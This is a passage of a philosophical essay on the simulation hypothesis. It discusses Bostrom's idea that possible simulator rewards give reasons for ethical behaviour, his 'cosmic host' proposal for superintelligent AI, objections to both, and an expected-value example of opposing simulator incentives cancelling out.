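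Bostrom's original paper suggests that the possibility of reward could give everyone a reason to behave ethically. Nobody can be sure of living at the base level, so even those who do have to consider that simulators may judge them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) extends this concern to superintelligent AI, arguing that we may have moral and practical reasons to build one that respects the norms of the cosmic host. The cosmic host is whoever's preferences matter most at the largest scale, perhaps advanced civilisations, simulators or a god. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that this proposal relies on assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AIs that need better support. Bostrom's earlier suggestion has the same weakness, since it works only if simulators tend to reward good behaviour.

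Simulators with opposite purposes can create incentives that cancel out, as they do for an AI that expects equal rewards from friendly and hostile simulators. Even when the incentives don't cancel exactly, the remainder may be small. Suppose a man thinks there is a 6% chance that an outrageous stunt would amuse the simulators and they would give him ten extra years of life, and a 4% chance that it would spoil their research and they would end his life ten years early. The stunt would gain him an average of 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, which may not be enough to justify going to prison for it.

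But even if we don't know what simulators want, the chances may not be nearly equal, because some considerations apply to simulators with very different purposes. Entertainers and historians can both run many short simulations with the computing power that one long simulation would need. The reason to expect a short future is therefore less likely to be cancelled by an opposing reason than the reason to be entertaining is. Simulators with unlimited computing power might let every universe run to its natural end, but Tomasik replies that civilisations inside those universes would probably run short simulations of their own.
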